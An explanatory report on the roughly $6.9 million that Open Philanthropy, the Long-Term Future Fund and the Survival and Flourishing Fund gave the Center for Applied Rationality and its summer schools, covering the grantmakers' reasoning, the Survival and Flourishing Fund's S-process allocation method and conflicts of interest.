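# Funding the Center for Applied Rationality to reduce AI risk: the grants and the reasoning behind them

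## CFAR, its AI-safety aim and the grants it received

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches people to reason and make decisions better, mainly at workshops. Its leaders worried about existential risk, meaning the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of its potential, and saw advanced artificial intelligence as a likely source. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shared this worry, and between 2016 and 2026 they gave or recommended about $6.9 million for CFAR and the summer schools attached to it. They paid for classes in clear thinking and hoped that some of the students would help make AI safe. Very little of the money went to AI research.

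### Workshops, summer schools and programmes with MIRI

CFAR's best-known product was its introductory workshop. Instructors taught participants to notice common errors of judgement, such as underestimating how long a project will take, and to form habits that correct them. Workshop fees covered part of the organisation's costs.

CFAR also helped run the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a two-week course for high-school students with exceptional ability in mathematics. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), SPARC had a budget of about $90,000 in 2015 and no full-time staff. Most of the people who ran it were volunteers, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then graduate students in computer science and AI. CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, the registered charity that receives money for a project without legal status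 of its own. In a successful 2015 application to another donor, the Future of Life Institute, SPARC's organisers proposed to teach students about choosing a career, with AI-safety research as "a primary consideration".

A European version followed in 2016. It grew into the European Summer Program on Rationality, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality* describes as a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. The programme later separated from CFAR, according to Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality — General Support*.

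CFAR's work with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety research group, was more directly related to AI risk. In 2015 CFAR ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which MIRI also used to find new researchers. Open Philanthropy, in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*, judged that the program had apparently succeeded at this. By 2019 the two organisations were also collaborating on a series of workshops for programmers.

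### From better reasoning to safer AI

The hope was that a class on estimating project times would make AI safer indirectly, through its effect on the people who took it. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund, described three ways this might happen.

One is recruitment, in which somebody comes to a workshop to learn about reasoning, meets people who work on existential risk, befriends some of them and eventually changes career. Many participants already had a loose connection to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the most effective ways of helping others, or to the "rationality community" that formed around LessWrong, a website about reasoning. Habryka thought CFAR had turned many of these passive members into people with strong social ties to the existential-risk field.

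Training can benefit the field of AI safety without adding people to it, for example by teaching a researcher to plan better or to catch a bad assumption a month sooner. Habryka thought that a share of workshop participants, many of whom were already working on important problems, had become substantially more effective.

The remaining route was to improve how a whole community argues. The early arguments that AI might be dangerous were hard to test by experiment, so people had to judge them by logic, analogy and general models of how technology develops. A group that does this badly can convince itself of almost anything. CFAR taught methods for doing it better, such as Double Crux, in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Habryka argued that as such methods spread, the community got better at deciding which ideas and projects deserved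 its resources.

A funder can check some of these results more easily than others. MIRI can count its hires, and CFAR can ask former participants whether they changed careers, though neither can be sure what would have happened otherwise. A gain in someone's competence is harder to observe, and most of the evidence comes from that person or their colleagues. Nobody has a good measure of the standard of argument in a community of thousands. The routes also call for different participants. An organisation that wants recruits should fill its workshops with able newcomers, while one that wants to improve the existing field should invite people already in it.

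### The announcement of December 2016

CFAR long presented itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it taught reasoning without favouring any particular use for it. On 3 December 2016, Anna Salamon, a cofounder and the executive director, announced on LessWrong that AI safety was now CFAR's explicit aim (*CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon 2016).

She wrote that work on AI safety was "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology, than by the number of people" who endorsed it. By collective epistemology she meant the ways a group forms and corrects its beliefs. CFAR would therefore try to improve both individual thinking and people's ability to think together, among the fairly small sets of people tackling existential risk. The groups she named were graduate students, researchers and project managers in AI who cared about the problem; students and others in effective altruism who were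 still choosing a career; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to work out how good thinking operates in a domain as confusing as this one.

Salamon distinguished this from advocacy. CFAR would spread general thinking skills, not its own opinions about AI strategy, because making AI safe was an unsolved research problem: "Nobody, today, has copyable opinions that will get us there." She called the approach "Brier boosting", after the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, so boosting it would mean less accurate forecasts, as a commenter soon pointed out.

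The change was also smaller than the headline suggested. After talking to visitors at an open house, Salamon added a note that CFAR would keep investing in the wider rationality community and still run some exploratory workshops with no deliberate link to AI. In the comments she said the ordinary workshops would continue too, partly because CFAR needed the revenue.

Several supporters objected, telling Salamon that they too thought AI safety immensely important and that CFAR should therefore stay neutral, since an open focus on AI might put off useful people who were wary of the subject. She replied later that month in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016). She wrote that CFAR could still give students all the information they would want from their own starting point, and introduce them to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers' views. It should not use any method on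 students that would work less well if they knew about it. She also admitted that she had handled the matter badly with two colleagues who had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation.

Two donors replied that they would stop giving, and both described their gifts as modest. One of them, a lawyer who had attended an early training camp, argued that if nearly everyone at CFAR believes AI risk comes first, the staff will be tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that lead to that conclusion. Others in the discussion welcomed the new clarity, and one said they would keep donating. Salamon still had trouble putting the mission into words. *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016) had put the change up for debate, and on that page she proposed "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential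 risk" and asked for help saying it more clearly.

Good Ventures, in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support* (2016), dates Open Philanthropy's first general grant to CFAR to July 2016, five months before CFAR announced its new mission. Open Philanthropy's first grant for SPARC came in May. The new mission therefore did not prompt the first large grants, but AI still played a part in them, and a well-informed funder could already see CFAR's AI-safety aim before the announcement. CFAR had run the MIRI programme a year before, and Open Philanthropy's account of the July grant describes CFAR as particularly interested in bringing people into work on AI risk. Salamon also wrote that CFAR had been planning partly with AI safety in mind since before the topic reached the newspapers.

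### Whose money it was and who decided

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a large grantmaker funded mostly by Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. A staff member investigates each grant before the organisation recommends it. Nick Beckstead led the work on the 2016 general grant, and Open Philanthropy names Claire Zabel as the investigator for 2020.

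The LTFF pools gifts from many donors. In 2018 Beckstead alone chose its grants, and that August he sent CFAR $174,021 from the fund. He described the grant in the EA Meta Fund's *July 2018* (2018), a joint statement for the LTFF and a sister fund. In 2019 a small team of managers chose the grants by voting and discussion, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, had to approve each one.

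The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million that Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, had given through another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. SFF now calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and evaluations, a changing group of outside assessors known as recommenders estimates each applicant's value, and donors use the results to decide what to give. Most of the money is Tallinn's, and some came from the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Andrew Critch, who had cofounded CFAR and later set up SFF with Tallinn's support, was one of the six recommenders in the round reported in SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019).

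The money came from three separate sources, but the people deciding how to spend it overlapped. The same man investigated Open Philanthropy's July 2016 grant and made the LTFF's 2018 grant, so each new funder's support was not necessarily an independent judgment of CFAR.

### The grants

The table lists the money for CFAR's own work and for the summer schools it sponsored. SFF labelled its rounds by quarter in 2019, mostly by half-year from 2020 to 2023, and by year alone from 2024 on.

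| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 | SPARC, over two years |
| July 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $1,035,000 | General support over two years, including $120,000 for the first European summer school |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $340,000 | European Summer Program on Rationality, over two years |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 | General support, over two years |
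| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 | SPARC |
| August 2018 | LTFF | $174,021 | Saving staff time and raising productivity; other uses allowed |
| April 2019 | LTFF | $150,000 | Unrestricted |
| 2019-Q3 | SFF | $110,000 | General support |
| 2019-Q4 | SFF | $200,000 | General support ($150,000 from SFF, $50,000 from Tallinn) |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $375,000 | General support for about one year, as an "exit grant" |
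| 2020-H2 | SFF | $254,000 | General support |
| 2021-H1 | SFF | $1,207,000 | General support |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $700,000 | SPARC, over two years |
| 2022-H2 | SFF | $450,000 | General support |
| 2026 | SFF | $5,000 | General support |

Open Philanthropy accounts for $4,314,000 of the total, spread over the seven grants it lists for CFAR. SFF's rounds come to $2,226,000 and the LTFF's two grants to $324,021. About $4.8 million of the total went to CFAR's workshops, staff and general running, and about $2 million to summer schools for teenagers. A good result from SPARC is little evidence about the adult workshops, and vice versa. CFAR also received fees, gifts from individuals and grants from other institutions.

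Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money until early 2020. After making an exit grant, a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other backers, it paid only for SPARC. From then on, SFF was the main supporter of CFAR's other work among the three funders. Its largest recommendation, in the first half of 2021, exceeded any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to CFAR.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) figures need more caution than the others because they are recommendations, and the fund warned in late 2019 that some of the grants it was announcing might not happen if they proved difficult to complete. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) reports a similar case, in which the managers recommended a further $150,000 for CFAR but did not end up paying it. It lists CFAR among applicants who had found money elsewhere or changed their plans. The table omits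 this $150,000.

A larger error can come from the "Receiving Charity" column in SFF's list. For years CFAR was the legal home of LessWrong and then of Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs the site, and donors who wanted to support either had to pay CFAR. LessWrong did its own fundraising and hiring, so CFAR was not free to spend this money on workshops. In the third quarter of 2019, for example, SFF recommended $260,000 to CFAR for LessWrong, and CFAR's own share of that round was the $110,000 in the table. Between 2019 and 2024 SFF listed about $8 million that CFAR was to receive for LessWrong, Lightcone and a few smaller projects. Adding up every line with CFAR as the receiving charity therefore gives more than $10 million, over four times what SFF recommended for CFAR itself.

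After the $450,000 in late 2022, CFAR's own work does not appear on the list again until 2026. The $5,000 it received that year came from a round in which SFF expected donors to give $63.64 million.

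## Open Philanthropy's case: paying for recruitment and better management

Open Philanthropy recommended its first general grant to CFAR, of $1,035,000, in July 2016, although it wrote that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we normally expect from our grantees". It had formed this impression from talking to CFAR's staff and to others connected with the organisation. It had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years, with the possible exception of the 2015 summer programme for MIRI. It meant most of the money to pay for fixing these problems.

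### The reasoning in 2016

Open Philanthropy thought that CFAR's values and goals broadly matched its own. It believed CFAR had already had some success in drawing talented people into the causes that effective altruists favour, particularly AI risk, and that more such recruitment would be valuable. CFAR was short of money and believed it could fix its organisational weaknesses with more funding. A better-run CFAR would recruit more effectively.

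There was good evidence that CFAR was short of money. Its fundraiser in the winter of 2015 had gone badly and left it with very small reserves. Many other organisations in the EA community had much more to spend. Open Philanthropy also thought that other donors were unlikely to pay for improvements on this scale. If so, the improvements would not happen without the grant.

The weaker step in the argument is the claim that a lack of money caused the bad management. An organisation may keep poor accounts because it cannot afford an accountant or because its leaders neglect the accounts, and a grant fixes only the first problem. On this point Open Philanthropy relied largely on CFAR's own view of itself. Two months earlier, when Open Philanthropy gave SPARC money for half of a new logistics manager's salary, its main reservation was that the new employee would work under CFAR's management. The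 July grant paid the other half.

### What the money was for

CFAR planned to spend the grant roughly as follows.

| Use | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| Scholarships for CFAR workshops | $100,000 | none |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | none |
| Half the pay of the employee shared with SPARC | $47,500 | $47,500 |
| Total | $627,500 | $407,500 |

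Organisational improvements took $720,000, or about 70% of the grant. CFAR wanted to raise salaries, hire an executive assistant and someone dedicated to operations, and pay an outside firm to do its accounts. It also wanted its senior staff to spend less time on sales.

The scholarships were the only item that paid directly for adults to attend workshops. Open Philanthropy hoped that some participants would change their career plans, whether to join organisations that work on global catastrophic risks or to do good as scientists or entrepreneurs. EuroSPARC was the pilot of the European summer school, a free eight-day course for about 20 students and 10 instructors. Open Philanthropy thought it would probably not go ahead that year without the grant.

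Most of the money was an investment in the organisation, and any return on it depended on how well CFAR worked afterwards. Dividing the $1,035,000 by the number of people CFAR recruited in those two years would therefore be a poor measure of the grant's value.

### Three examples of success

Open Philanthropy gave three cases that it thought "plausibly demonstrate" that CFAR's programmes influenced what people went on to do.

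One was the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large-scale risks, which Open Philanthropy had supported in 2015 and 2016. CFAR's workshops seemed to have played a significant role in its founding. The evidence came from conversations with CFAR, which had an interest in getting credit, and from some comments by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute and was in a good position to know.

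Another was the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which appeared to have recruited researchers for MIRI. MIRI could have counted these hires, but Open Philanthropy gave no number. One of the questions it planned to follow up was whether the programme had led to any new hires at MIRI.

The last was Wave, a company that made it cheaper for migrants to send money home. Its founder described CFAR as influential in the company's success. That is one person's opinion about one company that has nothing to do with AI, and it concerns training more than recruiting people into a new field.

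These cases made it reasonable to think that CFAR could have large effects, but they did not show how often it did. Open Philanthropy chose them for their success and did not compare them with the hundreds of other people who had taken a workshop.

### A lower value on recruiting for MIRI

When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it found the value of new researchers at MIRI hard to judge but guessed that recruiting them "might be quite valuable". By the time it published its reasons, it had finished a separate evaluation of MIRI and had a "substantially lower estimate" of the value of recruiting for MIRI, though it was still quite unsure.

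The revision matters because a recruiter's value depends on the work its recruits do. Suppose three people join MIRI only because of CFAR. If a funder halves its estimate of what a MIRI researcher achieves, it should roughly halve the credit it gives CFAR for recruiting them, even though CFAR recruited just as effectively.

CFAR (2019) accepted this reasoning in a progress report that December. It said its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought little of that research should lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly. By then CFAR depended on MIRI more than it had in 2016. About half of its workshop output in 2018 and 2019 went to joint programmes with MIRI that recruited and trained people for technical AI-safety research.

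Despite its low estimate of MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy later awarded it $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced the award, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then.

Open Philanthropy thought AI safety needed more people with experience in AI or machine learning. It worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without that background, and it was "highly uncertain" how valuable they would be to the field. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which CFAR and MIRI began running in 2018, partly addressed this concern. According to CFAR, most participants were programmers, and the rest included mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills. But a good programmer may never have trained a machine-learning model, and about half of the course was on rationality.

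### How far these were AI-risk grants

Open Philanthropy said in 2016, and repeated in 2018 and 2020, that it was interested in CFAR's workshops primarily because they introduced people to the EA community or strengthened their ties to it. It lists all seven of its CFAR grants under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although it has a separate heading for risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* likewise places the renewal within work on "growing and empowering the effective altruism community".

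Open Philanthropy still mentioned AI more than any other cause. All three general-support announcements refer to CFAR's particular interest in the talent pipeline for AI risk (how people hear of the field, join it and become useful in it) and to Open Philanthropy's own interest in such work. In 2016, two of Open Philanthropy's three examples of success were AI-risk organisations, and two of its six follow-up questions were about recruitment to AI-risk groups.

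In CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post, Anna Salamon wrote that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from AI-risk donors, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with AI risk in other ways. Salamon was describing donors in general, some years later, so Open Philanthropy's own statements are better evidence of its motives. According to those statements, Open Philanthropy made the grants to build the EA community, partly because it expected some of the new members to work on AI. Counting the full amount as AI safety spending would therefore be an overstatement.

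### The milestones and the 2018 renewal

Open Philanthropy hoped to see two things by the end of the first year. One was a substantially more effective organisation, and the other was former participants doing highly valuable work and giving CFAR some of the credit. In deciding whether to renew, Open Philanthropy planned to check CFAR against milestones that CFAR had set for itself:

- publishing measures of its impact, especially significant changes of plan by former participants
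- improving its accounting and financial reports
- sending quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to its board, and putting annual reviews and plans on its website
- raising money better, for instance by improving its donor database and holding open houses

Only the impact measures concerned what the workshops achieved. CFAR could meet the others through competent management, even if the workshops changed no one's career. Open Philanthropy said it would probably renew the grant if CFAR improved in these ways, and might also renew it if CFAR achieved something important and unforeseen.

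In its follow-up questions, Open Philanthropy asked how many changes of plan CFAR had documented and which were the most significant. It also asked how impressive the scholarship holders were, whether they would have come without a scholarship, and whether the European pilot had attracted good students. It wanted to hear from groups working on AI risk, not only from CFAR, whether they had found new staff or donors through CFAR's programmes.

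CFAR did publish some evidence in January 2017, when, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, it released case studies of its effect on MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Arbital, an online discussion platform. Open Philanthropy had already used two of these organisations as examples. Case studies can explain how a workshop might have led to a new organisation, but they cannot show how many participants changed their plans.

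A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $1,000,000 over two years. It wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". This is the best evidence that the 2016 grant did what most of its money was for, and it comes from a funder that had openly criticized CFAR's management. But in the short announcement, Open Philanthropy did not say which milestones CFAR had missed or how many people had changed careers.

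For the new funding, Open Philanthropy would judge CFAR mainly on whether it provided "adequate evidence of its programs resulting in improved career trajectories", and better bookkeeping would no longer be enough. Open Philanthropy did not say publicly what evidence would be adequate or how many careers would have to improve.

CFAR found this kind of evidence hard to produce. Its December 2019 progress report said it had improved its budgeting, finances and internal coordination, but had "limited ability to track the effects" of its workshops. Even when some participants said a workshop had led them to change careers, CFAR wrote, neither they nor its staff were good at predicting what would have happened otherwise. Dan Keys, the employee in charge of CFAR's impact reports, had also spent about 16 weeks of 2019 helping to run workshops, according to CFAR staff in a public question session,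 *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. CFAR planned to hire a second person to gather and analyse data, and to set up an outside advisory board that would publish reports on its progress.

The same progress report shows that better administration had not solved CFAR's staffing problems. Five of the 13 long-term employees who had left since CFAR began said burnout was a substantial reason. The staff was considerably smaller than in 2017 and 2018.

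### The exit grant of 2020

In a December 2019 financial overview, CFAR said that Open Philanthropy, its largest regular funder, had supported it at about $500,000 a year since 2016 and had "decided not to continue providing us general support at this time". A last payment of $375,000 would follow. Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* dates the award to February 2020.

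Open Philanthropy called this an "exit grant" that would give CFAR about one year of operating support. CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, so the $375,000 alone would cover a little over three months. CFAR had about a year's money in total, counting its cash, the grants it expected and what MIRI owed it for joint workshops. It usually aimed for 18 months' worth, and it warned that it needed new funders to avoid major cuts.

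Open Philanthropy gave no reason for leaving when it announced the grant. It described its interest in CFAR in almost the same words as in 2018, and did not say whether CFAR had passed the test it set that year. CFAR gave no reason in its financial overview either. In the progress report it admitted to having been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals and strategy to funders and others, but it did not connect this with the loss of the grant. A low opinion of MIRI doesn't fit the timing well either, since Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant within a few months of the exit. The decision shows that Open Philanthropy no longer wanted to fund CFAR's general work, but not that it had found the workshops ineffective.

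### The grants for SPARC

Open Philanthropy's support for SPARC outlasted its general support for CFAR. When it made the first grant in 2016, it admitted that it could hardly measure the effects of a three-year-old programme whose students were still at school. It relied on its high opinion of several instructors and on the students' obvious talent, and it hoped SPARC would make the students more aware of effective altruism and AI risk. It also wanted to free instructors such as Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt from logistics so that they could do other work. The 2018 renewal again mentioned effective altruism but not AI. By 2022 the hope was that students would take up ideas related to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*. This support also ended.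 Open Philanthropy's *SPARC General Support* records a final $180,000, paid to SPARC rather than CFAR, and its *FABRIC General Support 2024* (2024) records an exit grant of $582,000 to the organisation that now runs the European summer school.

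## The case made by the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In April 2019, while Open Philanthropy was still supporting CFAR, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave it $150,000. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the case for the grant, said he could have given arguments that were easier to defend in public for some grants in the round, but had tried to give the reasons that actually persuaded him. His account of CFAR is therefore unusually frank, and much of it rests on impressions that outsiders cannot check.

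The Long-Term Future Fund paid $875,150 to 21 grantees in that round. An unexpected donation of about $715,000 had arrived after applications closed, so the managers reopened them for two weeks. CFAR's grant was the largest, more than twice the size of either of the next two, which were $70,000 each for forecasting projects.

The size of CFAR's grant partly reflected its shortage of money and does not mean that Habryka thought it was the best organisation on the list. He called MIRI one of the most competent teams working on the long-term future but recommended only $50,000 for it because it already had solid funding.

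### What Habryka thought CFAR had achieved

Habryka thought CFAR's introductory workshops had done a lot of good in the past by spreading norms of reasoning and by training and recruiting people. He thought it possible that most of the value of the effective altruism and rationality communities came from sharing such norms. He compared them to the rules of evidence in science, which let researchers who have never met build on each other's work.

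Habryka thought these norms mattered for AI safety because experiments could not settle the early arguments for AI risk. He believed that a "naive empiricist" outlook, common among intellectuals, made it hard to take such arguments seriously, and that they could gain acceptance only in a community with the right habits of thought. If CFAR helped form that community, it deserves some credit for the existence of a field that takes AI risk seriously.

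This argument will mainly persuade people who already accept the case for AI risk. A sceptic could take the community's early agreement with that case as a sign that its norms let weak arguments through, rather than that they worked. Habryka's one concrete example was the spread of Double Crux, and he did not describe a particular decision it had changed.

He gave training and recruitment one sentence each and cited no numbers. His strongest praise for CFAR was in the entry for MIRI, where he listed CFAR and LessWrong among several projects that he saw as some of the main reasons the existential-risk community existed.

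### His doubts about its future

Habryka was unsure that CFAR could repeat these achievements. He wrote that all of its founding staff and many other early employees had left, and that he expected organisations to get much worse when this happened. In fact, Anna Salamon, a cofounder, was still executive director. Habryka thought she had become less involved in CFAR's strategy, but after talking to her he added a note that he was no longer sure.

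He was also worried about the introductory workshops, which he considered one of CFAR's best ways of having a large effect. He gathered from conversations with the staff that they did not find these workshops exciting and would rather improve other things than run more of them. He also thought CFAR was struggling to attract talented people, partly because it seemed to have lost momentum. This matters more for CFAR than for most employers because its instructors are supposed to exemplify the skills they teach.

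Habryka's last doubt was that the workshops might teach less epistemic rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs. The official classes had always leaned towards instrumental rationality, the skill of achieving one's goals. Participants had learned epistemic rationality mostly from private conversations with the original staff, who cared a great deal about the truth. The newer staff seemed to care less. If they kept teaching productivity without those conversations, he expected the workshops to lose much of their effect on the community's reasoning. He called such effects "the benefits I care about most".

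So the benefit he valued most was also the one he thought CFAR was most likely to lose. That alone might have led him to recommend a small grant or none.

### Why he recommended the grant anyway

Habryka's main reason for the grant was that CFAR might be harmed if it received nothing. CFAR had not held its usual fundraiser in the autumn of 2018. It believed it had made significant mistakes surrounding a decision by a community dispute panel that it had set up and was responsible for. It felt it should not ask the community for money until it had investigated what went wrong and published a statement. Habryka agreed with this choice and thought CFAR had responded well overall.

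Without the fundraiser, CFAR needed money much more than usual. Habryka thought there was a good chance that it would have to lay off a large part of its staff or take another irreversible step. He had not had time in this round to work out where CFAR was heading. The grant was meant to keep CFAR from taking drastic action until the next round, by which time he planned to have a firmer opinion.

A fund that supports CFAR now can stop in a few months, but if CFAR dismisses its instructors, a later grant may not bring them back. So a grant that keeps the choice open can be sensible even if the funder thinks CFAR is as likely to decline as to recover. The argument is weaker for a second grant, because by then the funder should know more about CFAR's prospects.

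At the rate CFAR expected to spend in 2020, the $150,000 grant would last less than six weeks. Habryka guessed that the fund would take new applications in about two months, but the wait was closer to three. To last until then, CFAR would also have needed workshop fees and other donations.

Habryka also had two hopeful reasons for funding CFAR. CFAR and MIRI were running workshops for programmers, which could focus almost entirely on epistemic rationality and so help CFAR develop better teaching material. He expected MIRI to pay for these workshops anyway, but they needed CFAR to exist and supply instructors. He also thought CFAR's explanations of its ideas had lacked robust and transparent reasoning, and he expected the events of the previous year to push it to improve.

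### How the managers chose the grants

Habryka described the voting in a comment on his *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the version of the writeup he posted for discussion. The managers and two advisers could first score every application from −5 to +5 in a spreadsheet. One adviser was Nick Beckstead, who had already backed CFAR at both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF. The managers then discussed every application that at least one person liked, called referees and applicants, and revised their scores. Almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3.

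Some fund managers disliked adding up scores because it favoured applications that everybody thought were vaguely good but nobody was excited about. Halfway through the review, the managers tried another method. Each proposed one list of grants worth 15% of the budget and a second list worth a further 45%. Managers could make the grants on their first list largely at their own discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The fund then added grants from the second lists until the money ran out.

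The two methods gave nearly the same list. The second added one grant and dropped another, and the managers used the second list for the final decision. They did not publish their votes on CFAR. If the budget was close to the $923,150 they recommended in total before two grants fell through, 15% of it was about $138,000. Habryka's share would not quite have covered the CFAR grant, so part of the grant probably needed wider support.

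### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave weight to enthusiasm more formally, through a method it calls the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". CFAR cofounder Andrew Critch helped develop it.

Each recommender gives every applicant a marginal value function, which specifies how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a certain amount. The first $50,000 might pay for an essential employee and the next $50,000 for a nicer office, so the value normally falls as the grant grows. Recommenders discuss the applicants and change their functions during the round.

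According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), each funder also specifies how valuable it would be to defer to each recommender, which determines how much weight that recommender's judgment gets. Software uses the funders' and recommenders' functions to simulate many ways of delegating the money. The funders can adjust the resulting amounts before finalizing the grants.

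In a later round, which distributed $9.6 million, recommenders described each function with three numbers. These were the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between them. With no curvature, the value of the next dollar after an applicant has received *x* dollars is

*v*(*x*) = *v*₀ × (1 − *x*/*m*),

where *v*₀ is the value of the first dollar and *m* is the amount at which further money becomes useless. The software then let the recommenders take turns, and at each turn it gave $1,000 of a recommender's share to whichever applicant that recommender valued most at that point.

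In an invented example, two recommenders, Mia and Tom, each have $40,000 to direct, and three organisations apply. The table shows the points each recommender assigns to the first dollar given to each organisation. The points for further dollars fall in a straight line, reaching zero at $100,000.

| Applicant (invented) | Mia | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Research institute | 0 | 10 | 5 |
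| Newsletter | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Mia gives her entire $40,000 to the workshop. The value to her of the workshop's next dollar falls to 10 × (1 − 0.4) = 6 points, the same as the newsletter's first dollar, only when her money runs out. Tom gives his $40,000 to the institute for the same reason. The newsletter gets nothing, although it has the highest average score and is the only applicant that both of them like. A committee that pooled the $80,000 and followed the average scores would have given the newsletter about $35,000 and the other two about $22,000 each.

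The allocation also depends on how much the funder trusts Mia and Tom. If Mia directed $60,000 and Tom $20,000, the workshop would get about $47,500, the newsletter $12,500 and the institute $20,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) intended this result. It wrote that its system generally favours what "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over what every recommender is excited about, and that its list does not represent the group's average opinion. This can appeal to a funder because unusual projects often divide people, and a committee looking for agreement will tend to reject them. The drawback is that one recommender's mistake can lead to a large grant.

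A veto offers some protection, since any recommender can use it to stop the round from officially endorsing a grant, which keeps the grant off the published list. But a funder may still use what it has learned and give the money anyway.

### What CFAR received from each funder

CFAR's awards in three of these rounds came from different mixes of funders. The last column compares each award with the total listed for that round.

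| Round | SFF | Jaan Tallinn | Jed McCaleb | Total | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q4 | $150,000 | $50,000 | none | $200,000 | 10% |
| 2020-H2 | $212,000 | $19,000 | $23,000 | $254,000 | 7% |
| 2021-H1 | none | $1,207,000 | none | $1,207,000 | 12% |

SFF started with money from Tallinn, so the first two columns do not represent two independent backers. In 2020 SFF gave CFAR nearly a third of the money it granted from its own account, while Tallinn gave CFAR less than 1% of what he personally contributed in that round.

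The 2021 award was almost five times as large as the one before it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) puts CFAR at the top of the list, ahead of university research groups and policy projects. The award came about a year after Open Philanthropy's exit grant and exceeded two years of Open Philanthropy's usual support.

None of the three announcements includes a reason for any individual grant. SFF lets recommenders publish their own assessments, but the closest thing to a public explanation is Habryka's 2019 writeup for the LTFF. He was a named recommender in all three rounds, but his views may have changed in the two years after the writeup, and the enthusiasm for the award may have come from other recommenders. The published list shows that no recommender vetoed CFAR.

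The size of an award is also an imperfect measure of enthusiasm. One recommender in the later $9.6 million round thought there was more money available than good places to put it, and said an applicant mostly had to seem better than leaving the money unspent. The formula also favored applicants who could plausibly use a large sum, because a higher *m* makes the value of each extra dollar fall more slowly. If the 2021-H1 round worked the same way, CFAR's $1,207,000 may partly reflect how much it said it could use.

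Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had paid for Open Philanthropy's grants to CFAR, joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $3,011,000 from Moskovitz for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, but CFAR's most recent award, of $5,000, came from Tallinn alone.

### Conflicts of interest

Habryka disclosed at the start of his 2019 writeup that he was "technically an employee of CFAR", because he worked on LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR. He said that LessWrong ran separately and that he felt no pressure to hold back criticism of CFAR as an organisation. He was slightly reluctant to criticise individuals harshly because he worked in the same building, but he thought the effect was small.

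The length and bluntness of Habryka's criticism support what he said about pressure. He still had a conflict of interest, because the main purpose of the grant was to help CFAR survive, and he had some stake in that since LessWrong relied on CFAR's support.

In 2019 the LTFF handled conflicts of interest informally. A manager with a possible conflict, or a colleague, described it in the shared spreadsheet, and the other managers decided whether that person should withdraw from the vote. Any manager could veto the grant. If the conflicted manager's vote had affected the result, the fund described the conflict in its public writeup and sometimes added a second opinion from a manager with weaker ties.

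The Centre for Effective Altruism later drafted stricter rules. Managers could not propose a grant to an organisation that employed them, and had to stay out of the decision unless they were arguing against the grant. They could still answer colleagues' questions neutrally. Read literally, these rules would have barred Habryka from proposing the April grant.

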